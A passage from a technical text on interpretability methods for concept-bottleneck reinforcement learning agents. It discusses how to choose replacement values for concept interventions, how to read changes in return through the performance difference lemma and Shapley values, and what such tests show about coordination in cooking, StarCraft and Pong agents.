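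The published code does not show which replacement value was used. *Concept MARL*, the guide to the code, explains how to train the agents and how the program reads true concept values for the concept loss, but it gives no instructions for interventions. Google Research's *run meltingpot* (2024), the script that trains and evaluates the agents, has a setting for the weight of the concept loss but none for a replacement value. Zero is the most likely value for most of the kitchen experiments, but this is inferred from the definition, which names zero.

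An average can also be a value that the agent never normally produces. If a teammate spends half its time in column 2 and half in column 8, its average column is 5, which might contain a counter where nobody can stand. Averaging logits can also make confident estimates uncertain. Suppose a cook assigns 99 per cent probability to the direction its teammate is facing at every step, with a logit of 4 for that direction and −2 for each of the others. If the teammate faces south half the time and east the other half, the average logits are 1 for south, 1 for east and −2 for north and west. These give probabilities of about 48, 48, 2 and 2 per cent, which the cook may never have produced at any single step.

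Grupen's follow-up test avoids this by averaging only the estimates for the direction the teammate faces most often. The result is a typical confident estimate, such as "south". Grupen then rearranged its four logits to make equally confident estimates of the other three directions. These are fixed plausible values, at least in form, although a confident "north" may be rare for a teammate that mostly faces south and east.

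### Draws that ignore the moment and draws that fit it

A random draw has the advantage of using only values the agent has produced before. The experimenter records the estimate over many episodes and picks a value at random from the recording. In a *marginal* draw, she ignores the current step. In a *conditional* draw, she picks only from moments when the agent's other estimates were close to their current values. Statisticians disagree about which is better, and the traffic light example shows why.

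Suppose the agent also estimates whether the cars in the next lane are moving, and this estimate agrees with the light 90 per cent of the time, but the action head ignores it. A marginal draw for the light is still the coin flip from before, with an effect of 6.9. For a conditional draw, the experimenter picks "green" 90 per cent of the time when the neighbouring cars are moving and 10 per cent of the time when they are not. This value matches the real light 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, so the return is about 0.95 and the effect shrinks to about 4. If the neighbouring cars always moved on green and stopped on red, a conditional draw would always equal the true colour and the effect would be zero, even though the agent acts only on the light.

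Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argue for marginal draws in methods that credit a model's output to its inputs by keeping some inputs and filling in the rest. They reason that setting an input is an intervention on the model, so the values filled in should not depend on the inputs kept. Otherwise, an input that the model ignores can get credit. In the traffic game, if the experimenter keeps the estimate of the neighbouring cars and fills in the light, the return is about 0.95 with conditional draws and −1.9 with marginal ones. Conditional draws would therefore make the estimate of the neighbouring cars seem to be worth nearly 3 points, even though the action head never uses it.

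Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, object to marginal draws. When two features are closely related, shuffling one independently creates combinations that rarely occur in the data, such as a green light with all the neighbouring cars stopped. The model was trained on few such cases, so its output there may be arbitrary, and related features can appear more important than they are. They recommend drawing conditionally, or retraining the model without the feature.

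For a concept intervention, Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal draws is stronger, because the aim is to find out what one trained policy depends on. A value drawn conditionally on the other estimates keeps the information they carry about the light, so the test measures only what the replaced estimate adds to them. That is worth knowing, but a low figure does not show that the policy ignores the estimate. Marginal draws can still produce strange combinations of estimates, so an experimenter who uses them has to check separately whether unfamiliar inputs caused the harm.

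Retraining has its own drawback because it produces a different agent. In simulated three-against-three games, Zabounidis and colleagues' strict agents won 74 per cent of the time with all five concepts and 69 per cent when trained without the concept for the attackers' strategy. With only two training runs of 100 test games each, that gap could be chance. But when the researchers overwrote the strategy estimate in agents that had it, the defenders moved to the side the new estimate indicated. Teams that have the concept therefore use it, even though a team can evidently learn to do without it. The retraining result alone could lead an experimenter to conclude that strategy barely matters.

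With random draws, it also matters how often a new value is drawn, which is seldom an issue for ordinary prediction models. In the tag game, robots equally close to two opponents tended to switch back and forth between them. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore defined the target concept so that the true target changes only after someone has tagged that opponent. Drawing a new target at every step would bring the switching back, and that alone might greatly reduce the return. Drawing once per episode would be a fairer test of whether the choice of target matters.

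### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, propose using whichever constant damages performance least. They worked mainly with language models, measuring how much the model's error rose when they replaced part of its internal activity. They point out that a replacement value can do damage both by deleting information about the current input and by "spoofing" the rest of the network with false information. Choosing the best constant helps minimize the spoofing, so the remaining damage better reflects what the deleted information was worth.

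In the traffic game, the best constant is "red", which lowers the agent's score by 5 points. Writing "green" lowers it by 7. The agent would lose 5 of those points even with the best constant, and the other 2 come from marking red lights as green. On this view, 5 is the best measure of how much the agent's performance depends on seeing the light, because no single colour written throughout the episode has a smaller effect.

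For a network that handles each input once, the best constant also does at least as well as any random draw that ignores the input, because the expected result of such a draw is an average over constants. The same holds for an agent if the experimenter draws one value per episode. If the experimenter draws a new value at every step, however, the best constant may reduce performance over the episode more than the random draws do. For example, a cook that walks towards its estimate of the teammate's position would get stuck in one spot with any constant, while changing values would keep it moving around the kitchen, where it might occasionally reach a pot and deliver soup.

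Finding the constant is also harder with an agent. Li and Janson can calculate how changing the constant affects the error, so they can adjust it gradually to lower the error. This calculation is usually impossible for an agent's return, which depends on a simulator, so the experimenter has to try values one at a time. That is easy for a yes-or-no concept, manageable for a position on a small grid, and slow for several concepts at once. After choosing a value, she also needs to measure the effect on fresh episodes. If she tries 40 positions and reports the best average, some of its advantage will be luck and the effect will look too small.

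Grupen's trial of four confident orientations comes close to such a search. The least harmful of the four gives an upper limit on the harm the best constant would do, since an untried value, such as a uniform guess, might do less.

### Evidence from trained teams

Sun and colleagues tried two values for each concept in a trained StarCraft team. The team, three ranged units against five close-combat units, won every game when left alone. Each of its latent concepts has an estimated probability of being present. The researchers forced this probability to 0 or to 1, one concept at a time, and played 10 games with each setting. They did so for the 11 concepts they had linked to features of the game, including these six:

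| Feature linked to the concept | Win rate, forced to 0 | Win rate, forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The unit's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The unit's last action | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Teammate 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

An experimenter who tried only 0 would rank movement direction among the most important concepts, level with enemy 1, while one who tried only 1 would rank it well below enemy 1. Over all 11 concepts, the team won 53 of 110 games with a concept's probability forced to 0 and 72 of 110 with it forced to 1.

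Ten games is a small sample for any single comparison. If the two settings were equally harmful, a gap as wide as 0 wins against 6 would occur about 1% of the time, and one as wide as 1 against 7 about 2% of the time. These are the two widest gaps out of 11, so they are slightly weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. The difference between 0.90 and 0.80 for teammate 1 is a single game, which is not evidence that the settings differ.

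One likely reason for the gaps is that a constant does more harm the more often it differs from the network's own estimate. If the traffic light were green nine times in ten, an undisturbed agent would return 9. Always writing "green" would then have an effect of about 5.1 and always writing "red" an effect of 9, which reverses their order. Similarly, if a StarCraft unit's concept for its own state is active most of the time, forcing it to 1 changes little and forcing it to 0 changes a lot.

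Neither setting removes everything the network computes for the concept. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the probability. Forcing the probability to 0 selects the "absent" list, but the network computes both lists from the unit's history, so they still change with what the unit observes. The intervention removes the information in the probability but not any in the lists. So a small drop in the win rate, as with teammate 1, is weak evidence that the team does not rely on the concept.

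In the tag game, Zabounidis and colleagues chose specific values to see whether behaviour changed in the way the concept's name suggests. The range concept is true when an opponent is within 0.8 map units and no more than 36 degrees off to the side. Over 1,000 simulated two-against-two games, forcing this concept to 1 made the defenders far more likely to perform the tag action. Extra tagging is more informative than a fall in reward, which almost any disruption could cause, because it is what one would expect if the action head uses the entry as a signal that an opponent is in range.

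The researchers also forced both defenders to have the same target, again over 1,000 games, and the defenders won less often than when each estimated its own. Either attacker is an ordinary target for either defender, so the harm probably came from giving both defenders the same one, which left the other attacker unopposed. Writing the same constant into every agent on a team may therefore destroy a division of labour that would survive if the agents were overwritten one at a time.

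### Erasing a property or switching it

Research on language models has more systematically compared removing information with substituting a specific alternative. These models have no concept layer, so researchers have to find a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, within activations that encode much else. Some methods try to erase the property, while others try to switch it, for example by making the activations for "the key" represent a plural subject.

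Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored both kinds of method on *completeness*, how thoroughly the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity*, how well it leaves other properties alone. They measured both with separately trained probes. A probe for the target property should do no better than chance after a perfect erasure, and should predict the opposite value with high confidence after a perfect switch. Their overall score, *reliability*, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 give a reliability of 0.64.

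Methods that erase a property were far less reliable than methods that switch it, plausibly because erasure is harder. Switching a subject from singular to plural only requires activations like those the model often produces for plural subjects. Erasure has to remove every trace of the property, and the model may have no ordinary state in which a subject is neither singular nor plural.

This result does not carry over directly to concept bottleneck policies, because overwriting an entry in the concept layer replaces everything in that entry. Completeness can still fail if information about the teammate leaks into other entries. An experimenter could check for this much as Canby and colleagues did, by overwriting a cook's estimates of its teammate and training a probe to recover the teammate's position from the remaining estimates.

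A probe trained to locate the teammate from the cook's estimates of the remaining concepts would probably do better than chance even without leakage, since a pot that has just received a tomato is a clue to where the teammate is standing. The fair comparison is with a second probe trained on the true values of those concepts. If the first probe locates the teammate more accurately, the cook's estimates are leaking information about the teammate's position.

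## Reading a change in reward as an effect

A concept intervention produces two averages: the return of the agent left alone, and the return of the same agent with an estimate overwritten. Let R be the return of an episode, and let do(ĉⱼ = v) mean writing the value v over the j-th concept estimate at every step. Then

effect on return = E[R] − E[R | do(ĉⱼ = v)],

where E is the average over all the episodes that could occur. A positive effect means that the intervention cost the agent reward. Grupen defines the measure this way and, for teams with a shared reward, treats it as a proxy for the intervention's impact on the team's behaviour.

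This change in reward is an *average causal effect*, taken over everything that varies between episodes, such as starting positions, chance events and the agent's random choices of action. The trained policy, the environment (including any partners) and the replacement value stay fixed, and changing any of them may change the result.

Effects are also hard to compare across games, because they are in units of reward. Dividing by the undisturbed return helps only if returns stay well above zero. Writing "green" at every step of the traffic-light game lowers the return by 7.0, from 5 to −2, and calling this a "loss of 140 per cent" is correct but not very meaningful.

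### One mistake and what follows from it

Grupen's formula uses sₜ for the state of both the undisturbed agent and the overwritten one, but the two are usually in different states after the first changed action. The effect on return therefore combines the first mistake with everything that follows from it.

Suppose the experimenter sets the agent's estimate to "green" at the first of the ten steps of the traffic-light game and does not intervene again. Half the time the light is green anyway and nothing changes. Otherwise the agent goes on red, loses 3 points and ends the episode. It then misses the other nine steps, which would have earned it 4.5 points on average. The expected loss is ½ × (3 + 4.5) = 3.75 points. Of this, 1.5 is the immediate penalty and 2.25 is lost future reward, so most of the effect comes from steps at which the experimenter did nothing.

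The *performance difference lemma* extends this calculation to interventions that last the whole episode. It is usually credited to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which uses it to study how much changing a policy improves it. The lemma holds for any two policies, even when the second is worse, so it also covers an agent with an overwritten estimate. That agent follows a second policy, π′, which chooses actions as the original policy π would if the estimate always had the value v.

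Let Vₜ(s) be the return that π expects to collect from step t onwards, starting in state s. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the return it expects if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between them:

Aₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s).

If the first light is red, the original agent waits, and its expected reward from the remaining steps is 4.5. Going would give −3, so going has an advantage of −7.5.

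The proof takes a few lines, and *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) contains a short version. On average, the advantage of an action equals the reward it brings, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one:

Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ)].

Now let π′ play an episode and add up these terms. Each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the values cancel except that of the first state. (The value after the last step is zero.) What remains is the total reward minus V₁(s₁). Averaged over episodes, the total reward is the expected return of π′, written J(π′), and V₁(s₁) is the expected return of π, written J(π). Therefore

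J(π′) − J(π) = E over episodes of π′ [ Σₜ Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

and the effect on return is the same sum with its sign reversed.

Kakade and Langford state the lemma for tasks with no fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. Wen Sun's *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021) proves that version step by step and leaves the version for fixed-length episodes as an exercise. In both versions, the state must include everything that affects the future. For a cook with a partner, that includes the partner's position and any memory it has.

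If the experimenter writes "green" at every step, the agent wrongly goes whenever the light is red. Going on red at step t has an advantage of −(3 + ½ × (10 − t)), because each of the remaining 10 − t steps is worth half a point. The agent meets its first red light at step t with probability (½)ᵗ. The first step therefore contributes 3.75 to the effect, the second 1.75 and the third about 0.81, and all ten add up to 7.0. About 3.0 of this is the penalty for going on red, and 4.0 is lost future reward.

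Writing "red" at every step has an effect of 5, none of which comes from lost future reward. The agent gives up 1 point at each green light, but waiting does not change which lights come next or how long the episode lasts.

### Adding up mistakes from recorded episodes

The lemma averages over the states that the overwritten agent visits. Using recordings of the undisturbed agent instead, and adding up the reward that each wrong action would lose at each step, leaves out the effect of the change in which states the agent visits. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on training algorithms, splits the lemma into this sum and a correction for that change.

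In the traffic-light game the correction is −19.25. The undisturbed agent reaches all ten steps, so the sum over recordings is ½ × (7.5 + 7 + … + 3) = 26.25, nearly four times the true effect. The sum is too large because it includes ten chances of a fatal mistake, although an episode can end only once. In other games the correction could increase the effect, for example if a cook's first wrong turn leads to a part of the kitchen where further wrong turns lose more reward. Since the correction can go in either direction, the effect can't be safely estimated without running the overwritten agent.

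The total effect is well defined, but its division between time steps is partly a matter of convention. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states the lemma with the two policies in opposite roles, so the experimenter follows the original agent's episodes and scores its actions with the overwritten agent's values. For writing "green" at every step, the total is again 7.0, but the first step's share falls from 3.75 in the earlier calculation to about 0.5, and the last step's rises from almost nothing to 1.5. The first step counts for less because an agent that will treat every later light as green gains little from being saved at the first one.

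The lemma also explains how an intervention can raise the expected return. If the original policy already takes the best possible action in every state, no action has a positive advantage, so overwriting an estimate can't raise the expected return. A rise therefore shows that the agent was making mistakes that the intervention corrected. For example, Zabounidis and colleagues' robots won more often when their estimates were replaced with accurate ones.

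### When the effect is zero

An agent can depend on an estimate even if replacing it has no effect on reward, because the estimate may decide between equally good actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it does not. The sign determines the turn, but removing it does not change the reward because both routes are equally short.

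Total reward can also stay the same even though the agent uses the estimate, because overwriting it helps in some situations and hurts in others. A cook might use its estimate of its teammate's position to avoid collisions in a narrow passage, but also to give way unnecessarily where there is plenty of room. Overwriting the estimate would then slow the cook in the passage and speed it up elsewhere, and the two effects could cancel.

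Reward may also change little because the replacement value is close to the agent's usual estimate. An experimenter can check for this by recording how often the replacement differs from the agent's estimate and by trying other values.

The return may also be at its minimum before any intervention. In a game with no penalties, a team that never delivers soup will score zero under every intervention. This minimum can also hide differences between concepts. If overwriting the pot's contents and overwriting the teammate's position both reduce a team's return to zero, the measured effects are equal, even if one intervention leaves the agents one step short of a delivery and the other leaves them walking into walls.

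Finally, another estimate may contain the same information. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it can tell when the soup is ready, and has two estimates that reveal this. Overwriting either one alone has no effect because the agent still has the other. The opposite can happen too, when the agent needs both of two estimates to earn anything:

| Estimates left intact | Return if either is enough | Return if both are needed |
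|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first | 10 | 0 |
| Only the second | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If either estimate is enough, replacing one alone has an effect of 0, and replacing both has an effect of 10. If the agent needs both, replacing either one alone has an effect of 10, and so does replacing both. Testing one concept at a time and adding the effects would therefore give a total dependence of 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, although each agent has 10 points to lose.

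### Sharing the credit

The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are concepts. Suppose the experimenter overwrites every estimate, then restores them one at a time in random order. A concept's Shapley value is the average rise in return when its estimate is restored.

If v(C) is the return when only the concepts in the set C are intact, and there are n concepts in all, concept i receives

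φᵢ = Σ over sets C without i of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where |C| is the number of concepts in C. The fraction is the share of the possible orders in which exactly the concepts in C come before i.

When either estimate is enough, the one restored first adds 10 and the other adds nothing. When the agent needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives each estimate a credit of 5 in both cases. The credits always add up to the difference between the return with everything intact and the return with everything overwritten, whereas the separate effects may not. But the credits don't show whether the agent needs both concepts or just one, so with only a few concepts it is better to report the returns themselves, as in the table.

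Beechey and colleagues' method, SVERL-P, applies the rule to the features an agent observes, and the same calculation works for concept estimates. To remove a feature, they average the agent's action probabilities over the states it normally visits in which the remaining features have the same values. They then run the resulting policy and measure its return. The *local* version removes features in only one state, and the *global* version removes them in every state.

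One of their examples is a small grid in which the best move is east in one starting square and north almost everywhere else. The global credit is 1.43 for the agent's x-coordinate and 0.64 for its y-coordinate. In the other starting square, however, the y-coordinate has a negative local value, because an agent that knows only y becomes more likely to go east when it should go north. In a game where a taxi has not yet collected its passenger, knowing the destination also gets negative credit, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination too early.

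A negative value does not mean that the complete agent would do better without the feature. The value is an average that includes cases where other features are missing too, and the feature may do harm only in those cases.

They also explain why the return has to be measured by running the altered agent. Earlier researchers had applied Shapley values to the agent's *value function*, its own prediction of its return. In a grid where north is always the best move, that approach gives the y-coordinate a Shapley value of −0.5 in one square, although knowing y changes only the prediction, never what the agent does.

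The method averages over states that match the known features, so it shares the drawback of conditional draws. In the traffic-light game with neighbouring cars, it credits about 5.5 to the light and about 1.4 to the cars, even though the action head ignores the cars. Marginal draws would credit all 6.9 to the light. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) acknowledge this problem in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, a longer treatment of the theory, and note that their approach also works with marginal draws.

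Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of sets of concepts doubles with each concept added. Twenty concepts form more than a million sets, so running 500 episodes for each would take over 500 million episodes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation with FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to predict the returns and the Shapley values across many states and sets of features. These predictions introduce their own errors, as *BXRL* (2026) points out. That paper also extends SVERL-P by replacing the return with any numerical measure of behaviour, such as how often a cook passes a dish across the counter.

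For a single finished policy, two simpler methods may be enough. The experimenter can sample a few hundred random orders instead of trying every set. Beechey and Şimşek decided against sampling partly because it would have to be repeated whenever the policy changed, but a finished policy no longer changes. The experimenter can also group the concepts. Three groups, such as those about the agent, its teammate and the pots, have only eight combinations. Grupen's test for coordination already uses one such group. It overwrites all the estimates about a teammate together, so duplicated information within the group cannot hide the effect.

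### Changed moves and lost games

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by measuring how often an intervention changes the agent's action. This requires no further play, and it detects that the agent uses an estimate even when replacing it doesn't lower the reward, as with the road sign. But it gives a trivial change of action the same weight as a disastrous one. At the first traffic light, replacing the estimate with "green" or with "red" changes the action half the time in each case, but "green" lowers the reward by 3.75 points and "red" by only 0.5.

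Pravetz measured both actions and wins for the Go agent whose action head receives only the number of the current cluster. The override test used 500 board positions, with five alternative cluster numbers for each. The agent's move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. In the median position, four of the five alternatives changed the move, though in some positions the cluster number made little difference.

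Pravetz reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁵ against the hypothesis that the cluster number has no effect on the move. That figure matches a test of a different hypothesis, that overrides change the move 50 per cent of the time. This action head always plays the highest-scoring move, so if the cluster number had no effect, no override would have changed a move. The useful result is the rate of changed moves, which measures how often different clusters lead to different moves.

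A separate test left the cluster numbers unchanged but made the agent play a random legal move whenever the position fell into a chosen cluster. Doing this for C16, which covers 15.4 per cent of positions, cut the agent's wins from 100 per cent to 51.8 per cent. For C47, the most common cluster, which covers 33.0 per cent, wins fell only to 90.6 per cent. In terms of the lemma, a random move is probably much worse than the agent's own in C16 positions but often does little harm in C47 positions.

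Playing random moves in the C16 positions does more than remove the information in that cluster, so the drop to 51.8 per cent doesn't measure the value of that information alone. The agent trained to imitate GnuGo won nearly every game with no information about the board, so much of the drop may come from the random moves being bad. A fixed, sensible move in those positions might lose far fewer games. Pravetz describes 51.8 per cent as close to the level of a random agent, but random agents won only 3.5 per cent.

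### How many episodes, and how many agents

The true effect is an average over all possible episodes, and an experiment samples only some of them. In the traffic-light game, the return has a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the undisturbed agent and 1.4 for the agent that always reads "green". With 100 episodes for each agent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect extends about 0.42 on either side of the estimate. Running four times as many episodes would halve that margin.

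These figures depend on the experimenter knowing roughly how much the returns vary. Kakade and Langford bound the number of samples their algorithm needs with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only the highest and lowest possible values. The game's rules limit the undisturbed traffic-light agent's return to between −3 and 10. With that range, the inequality requires about 1,250 episodes to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence, whereas the usual calculation from the standard deviation gives about 40. The guarantee is useful mainly when a rare disaster could dominate the average but might not appear in a small sample.

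Playing episodes in pairs makes the comparison more precise. The experimenter runs the undisturbed and overwritten agents with the same random seed, so that both face the same lights, and averages the differences between their returns. A lucky series of lights then tends to help both agents, so its effect partly cancels out in the difference. When the experimenter writes "green" at every step, about 56 pairs give the same precision as 100 episodes of each kind played separately.

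Pairing episodes works best when the program uses separate sequences of random numbers for the environment and for the agents' actions. If they share one sequence, a single changed action can shift all the later numbers, and the two episodes soon have little in common. Even with separate sequences, pairing helps less as the two episodes reach different states.

Testing many concepts raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agent uses none of 20 concepts and the experimenter tests each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is about 64 per cent if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests, giving 0.25 per cent for each concept.

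Pravetz tested 64 clusters with 500 games each. Removing C16 cut the agent's win rate to 51.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.4 points either way, so the effect is far too large to be chance. The next three largest effects left win rates of 90.6, 90.6 and 92.8 per cent, and 500 games per cluster are too few to rank them. Pravetz also reports that removing any of three other clusters raised the win rate, and suggests that these clusters encode poor strategy. But the stated baseline is 100 per cent, which cannot be improved on. A likelier explanation is that the baseline varied slightly between runs.

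To claim that an agent does not depend on a concept, the experimenter should decide in advance how large a loss in reward would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that size. In the kitchen, an interval from −0.2 to 0.3 soups would support the claim, but one from −4 to 5 would not. Finding no significant effect is not enough, because a very small experiment will usually find none even if the agent does depend on the concept.

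Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty about one policy, but gives no information about other policies that the same training might have produced. Grupen trained ten kitchen policies and ran each for 100 episodes on each of five seeds. The effect for each policy is therefore estimated from 500 episodes, but any claim about the training method is based on a sample of ten policies.

Suppose five of ten policies had an effect of 20 and the other five had none. The average would be 10, which describes none of the policies, and its interval would be about 7.5 either way however many episodes the experimenter played. Plotting each policy's effect separately would show the two groups. An experimenter who chose a policy because its effect looked striking, then reported that effect from the same episodes, would exaggerate it.

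### An agent's own loss and its partners' reactions

In a team, the lemma treats an agent's partners as part of the environment, so the advantages already include their reactions. If a cook stops bringing dishes after its concept estimates are overwritten, and a partner responds by fetching them itself, the effect on return will be small even though the cook has become useless.

Some games give each agent a separate reward, and Grupen records the average reward of every agent under each intervention. These averages show which agents lost reward but not why. A partner's reward may fall because the partner reacted badly to the change, or because the cook whose concept estimates were overwritten is standing in its way.

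The experimenter could separate the two by replaying the partner's actions. This means recording an undisturbed episode, then repeating it from the same seed with the first cook's estimate overwritten and the second cook repeating its recorded actions. If the team normally delivers 20 soups, but delivers 6 with the replayed partner and 12 with a partner that is free to react, then the first cook's altered behaviour alone reduces deliveries by 14. The partner's reactions recover 6 of those, so the overall effect is a loss of 8 soups.

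However, the replayed partner may try to pick up a dish that is no longer there and carry on as if it had one, so the loss of 14 probably includes some failures that would not happen with a live partner. A milder intervention would let the second cook act normally but replace its estimates of the first cook with those from the recording. The second cook could then still respond to an empty pot, but not directly to the first cook's strange behaviour.

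Agents can also substitute for each other, much as two estimates can. When two cooks meet in a narrow passage, only one has to give way. If the experimenter overwrites just one cook's estimate of the other, the reward may not fall, because the other cook steps aside. The dependence appears only when the experimenter overwrites both estimates at once and neither cook moves.

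## What the interventions showed about teams of agents

Grupen's main experiments use the game Collaborative Cooking. Two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each tomato put in the pot earns 1 point, pouring the soup earns 1 and delivering it earns 20. A complete soup is therefore worth 24 points, and the return depends mostly on the number of deliveries.

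Grupen ran the test for coordination on the ten policies trained in the basic kitchen, for 500 episodes each. The intervention overwrote each cook's estimates of its teammate's position and orientation, and of what the teammate was holding.

In the team that divided the labour between tomatoes and dishes, this intervention caused what Grupen calls a catastrophic drop in return. In the team whose cooks worked separately on opposite sides of the kitchen, it did not reduce the return. The thesis shows these returns, and the other intervention results from the kitchens and Capture the Flag, in charts but gives no numbers in the text.

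In their workshop paper, Grupen and colleagues claim that the method reliably detects coordination. As evidence, they describe how the test agreed with the recorded games in these two teams. To measure reliability, someone would have to watch all ten teams, sort them into coordinated and independent without knowing the test results, and count how often the test disagreed. Grupen doesn't report such a count or say how many of the ten teams coordinated. No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026.

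### What a fall in return can mean

An agent can depend on information about a teammate without coordinating, even if coordination always requires such information, as Grupen argues. Two cooks who work separately might still use their estimates of each other to avoid collisions. Overwriting those estimates would make the cooks block each other and complete fewer deliveries, even though they had never shared any work. In Clean Up, Grupen similarly traced a link between two agents' rewards to a collision.

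The experimenter could check for collisions by counting how often another agent blocks a cook's move, with and without the intervention. She could also record the rewards for tomatoes, pouring and delivery separately. If the cook who fetches dishes no longer arrives at the right moment, pots will stay full for longer, and the team will lose a larger share of its pouring and delivery rewards than of its tomato rewards. If the main problem is collisions, all three will probably fall together.

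An agent may also use its estimate of another agent as a substitute for information about something else. The clearest example comes from the Atari game Pong, in which the agent moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents called SCoBots on Pong and eight other Atari games. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and other properties. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects, and a small network learns to choose actions from these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a readable decision tree.

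The tree for Pong showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to track.

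To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing as before. The trained SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game, even though maps of which parts of the screen influenced those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. The agent was using the opponent's paddle to find the ball. An experimenter who applied Grupen's reasoning here might instead conclude that the two players, who are opponents, were coordinating, because removing information about one ruined the other's performance.

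Hiding an object gives the agent an unusual input, which might itself lower performance. The researchers therefore also used a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), a follow-up to this work, notes that changing the opponent's behaviour lowers performance too. It also introduces a large set of modified Atari games, most of them easier than the originals, and finds that deep reinforcement-learning agents consistently rely on such shortcuts, whichever algorithm trained them.

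In a kitchen, a cook might likewise use its teammate's position as a clue to how full the pot is, especially when the pot is outside the small area the cook can see. Overwriting the position estimate would then lower the return because the cook had lost track of the pot. One can check this by overwriting the teammate estimates while setting the pot estimates to their true values. If most of the drop in return disappears, the cook was probably using its teammate to keep track of the pot.

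### What it can mean when the return stays the same

When the return stays the same, Grupen rules out only *explicit* coordination, in which agents directly use signals from each other. Agents can still coordinate without any information about each other.

Another experiment in the thesis demonstrates this. Three pursuers try to catch an evader on a map whose edges wrap around. Pursuers that simply run straight at the evader start to fail once it is as fast as they are. Grupen also trained pursuers that could see the evader but not each other. Each learned to approach from its own fixed direction, and together they could still catch an evader slightly faster than themselves, though they failed when their speed was 80 per cent of the evader's or less. Grupen classes these pursuers as coordinated, through roles that are in effect assigned before the chase begins. If they had had estimates of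 one another, overwriting them would presumably have made no difference. (Pursuers that could see each other succeeded at half the evader's speed.)

Two cooks could coordinate in the same way, with one always carrying tomatoes and the other dishes. They could also coordinate through the objects they move. If one cook fetches a dish whenever its estimate of the pot shows that the soup is ready, it responds to its teammate's work without needing to know where the teammate is. Overwriting its estimates of the teammate would not affect this behaviour.

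Agents may also get information about their teammates by another route through the network. In Sun and colleagues' StarCraft team, overwriting the concept linked to one teammate did little harm, but the units could still get information about that teammate from the team's shared summary of concepts. Grupen's cooks share no such summary, so if overwriting a concept does no harm, the result is easier to interpret.

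### How much coordination a kitchen requires

Grupen also compared kitchens by overwriting the teammate estimates in all the policies trained for each layout and averaging the returns. In the *impassable* kitchen, a divider separates the cooks and each can reach only some of the ingredients, so they have to pass items across. The return dropped to nearly zero for every policy. In the *passable* and *asymmetric* kitchens, passing items over a counter is the most efficient way to get them to and from the pot, but a cook can also manage alone. The return fell significantly in these kitchens, though not to zero. It fell much less in the basic kitchen than in the impassable one because the average included teams that worked independently.

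This ranking fits what the layouts physically allow, which is some evidence that the test measures what it is meant to. But an average over policies depends on what the teams learned as well as on what the kitchen requires. In the passable kitchen, a cook can do the whole job alone, yet overwriting the teammate estimates still lowered the average return. This shows that many of the trained teams used information about their teammates even though the kitchen did not require it.

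The policy that the intervention harms least is a better test of whether a kitchen requires coordination. If even one team performs well with its teammate estimates overwritten, the kitchen doesn't require the cooks to use information about each other. If every team fails, the kitchen may require that information, or training may not have produced a team that can do without it.

The second possibility is realistic even in the impassable kitchen. One cook could put a tomato on the divider whenever there was space, and the other could pick up whatever it found there. They would depend on each other for every soup but would only need to know where the tomatoes were. The near-zero returns suggest that none of the trained teams worked like this, unless false information about the teammate was enough to disrupt a team that could have managed with no information about the teammate at all.

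### Which information the cooks used

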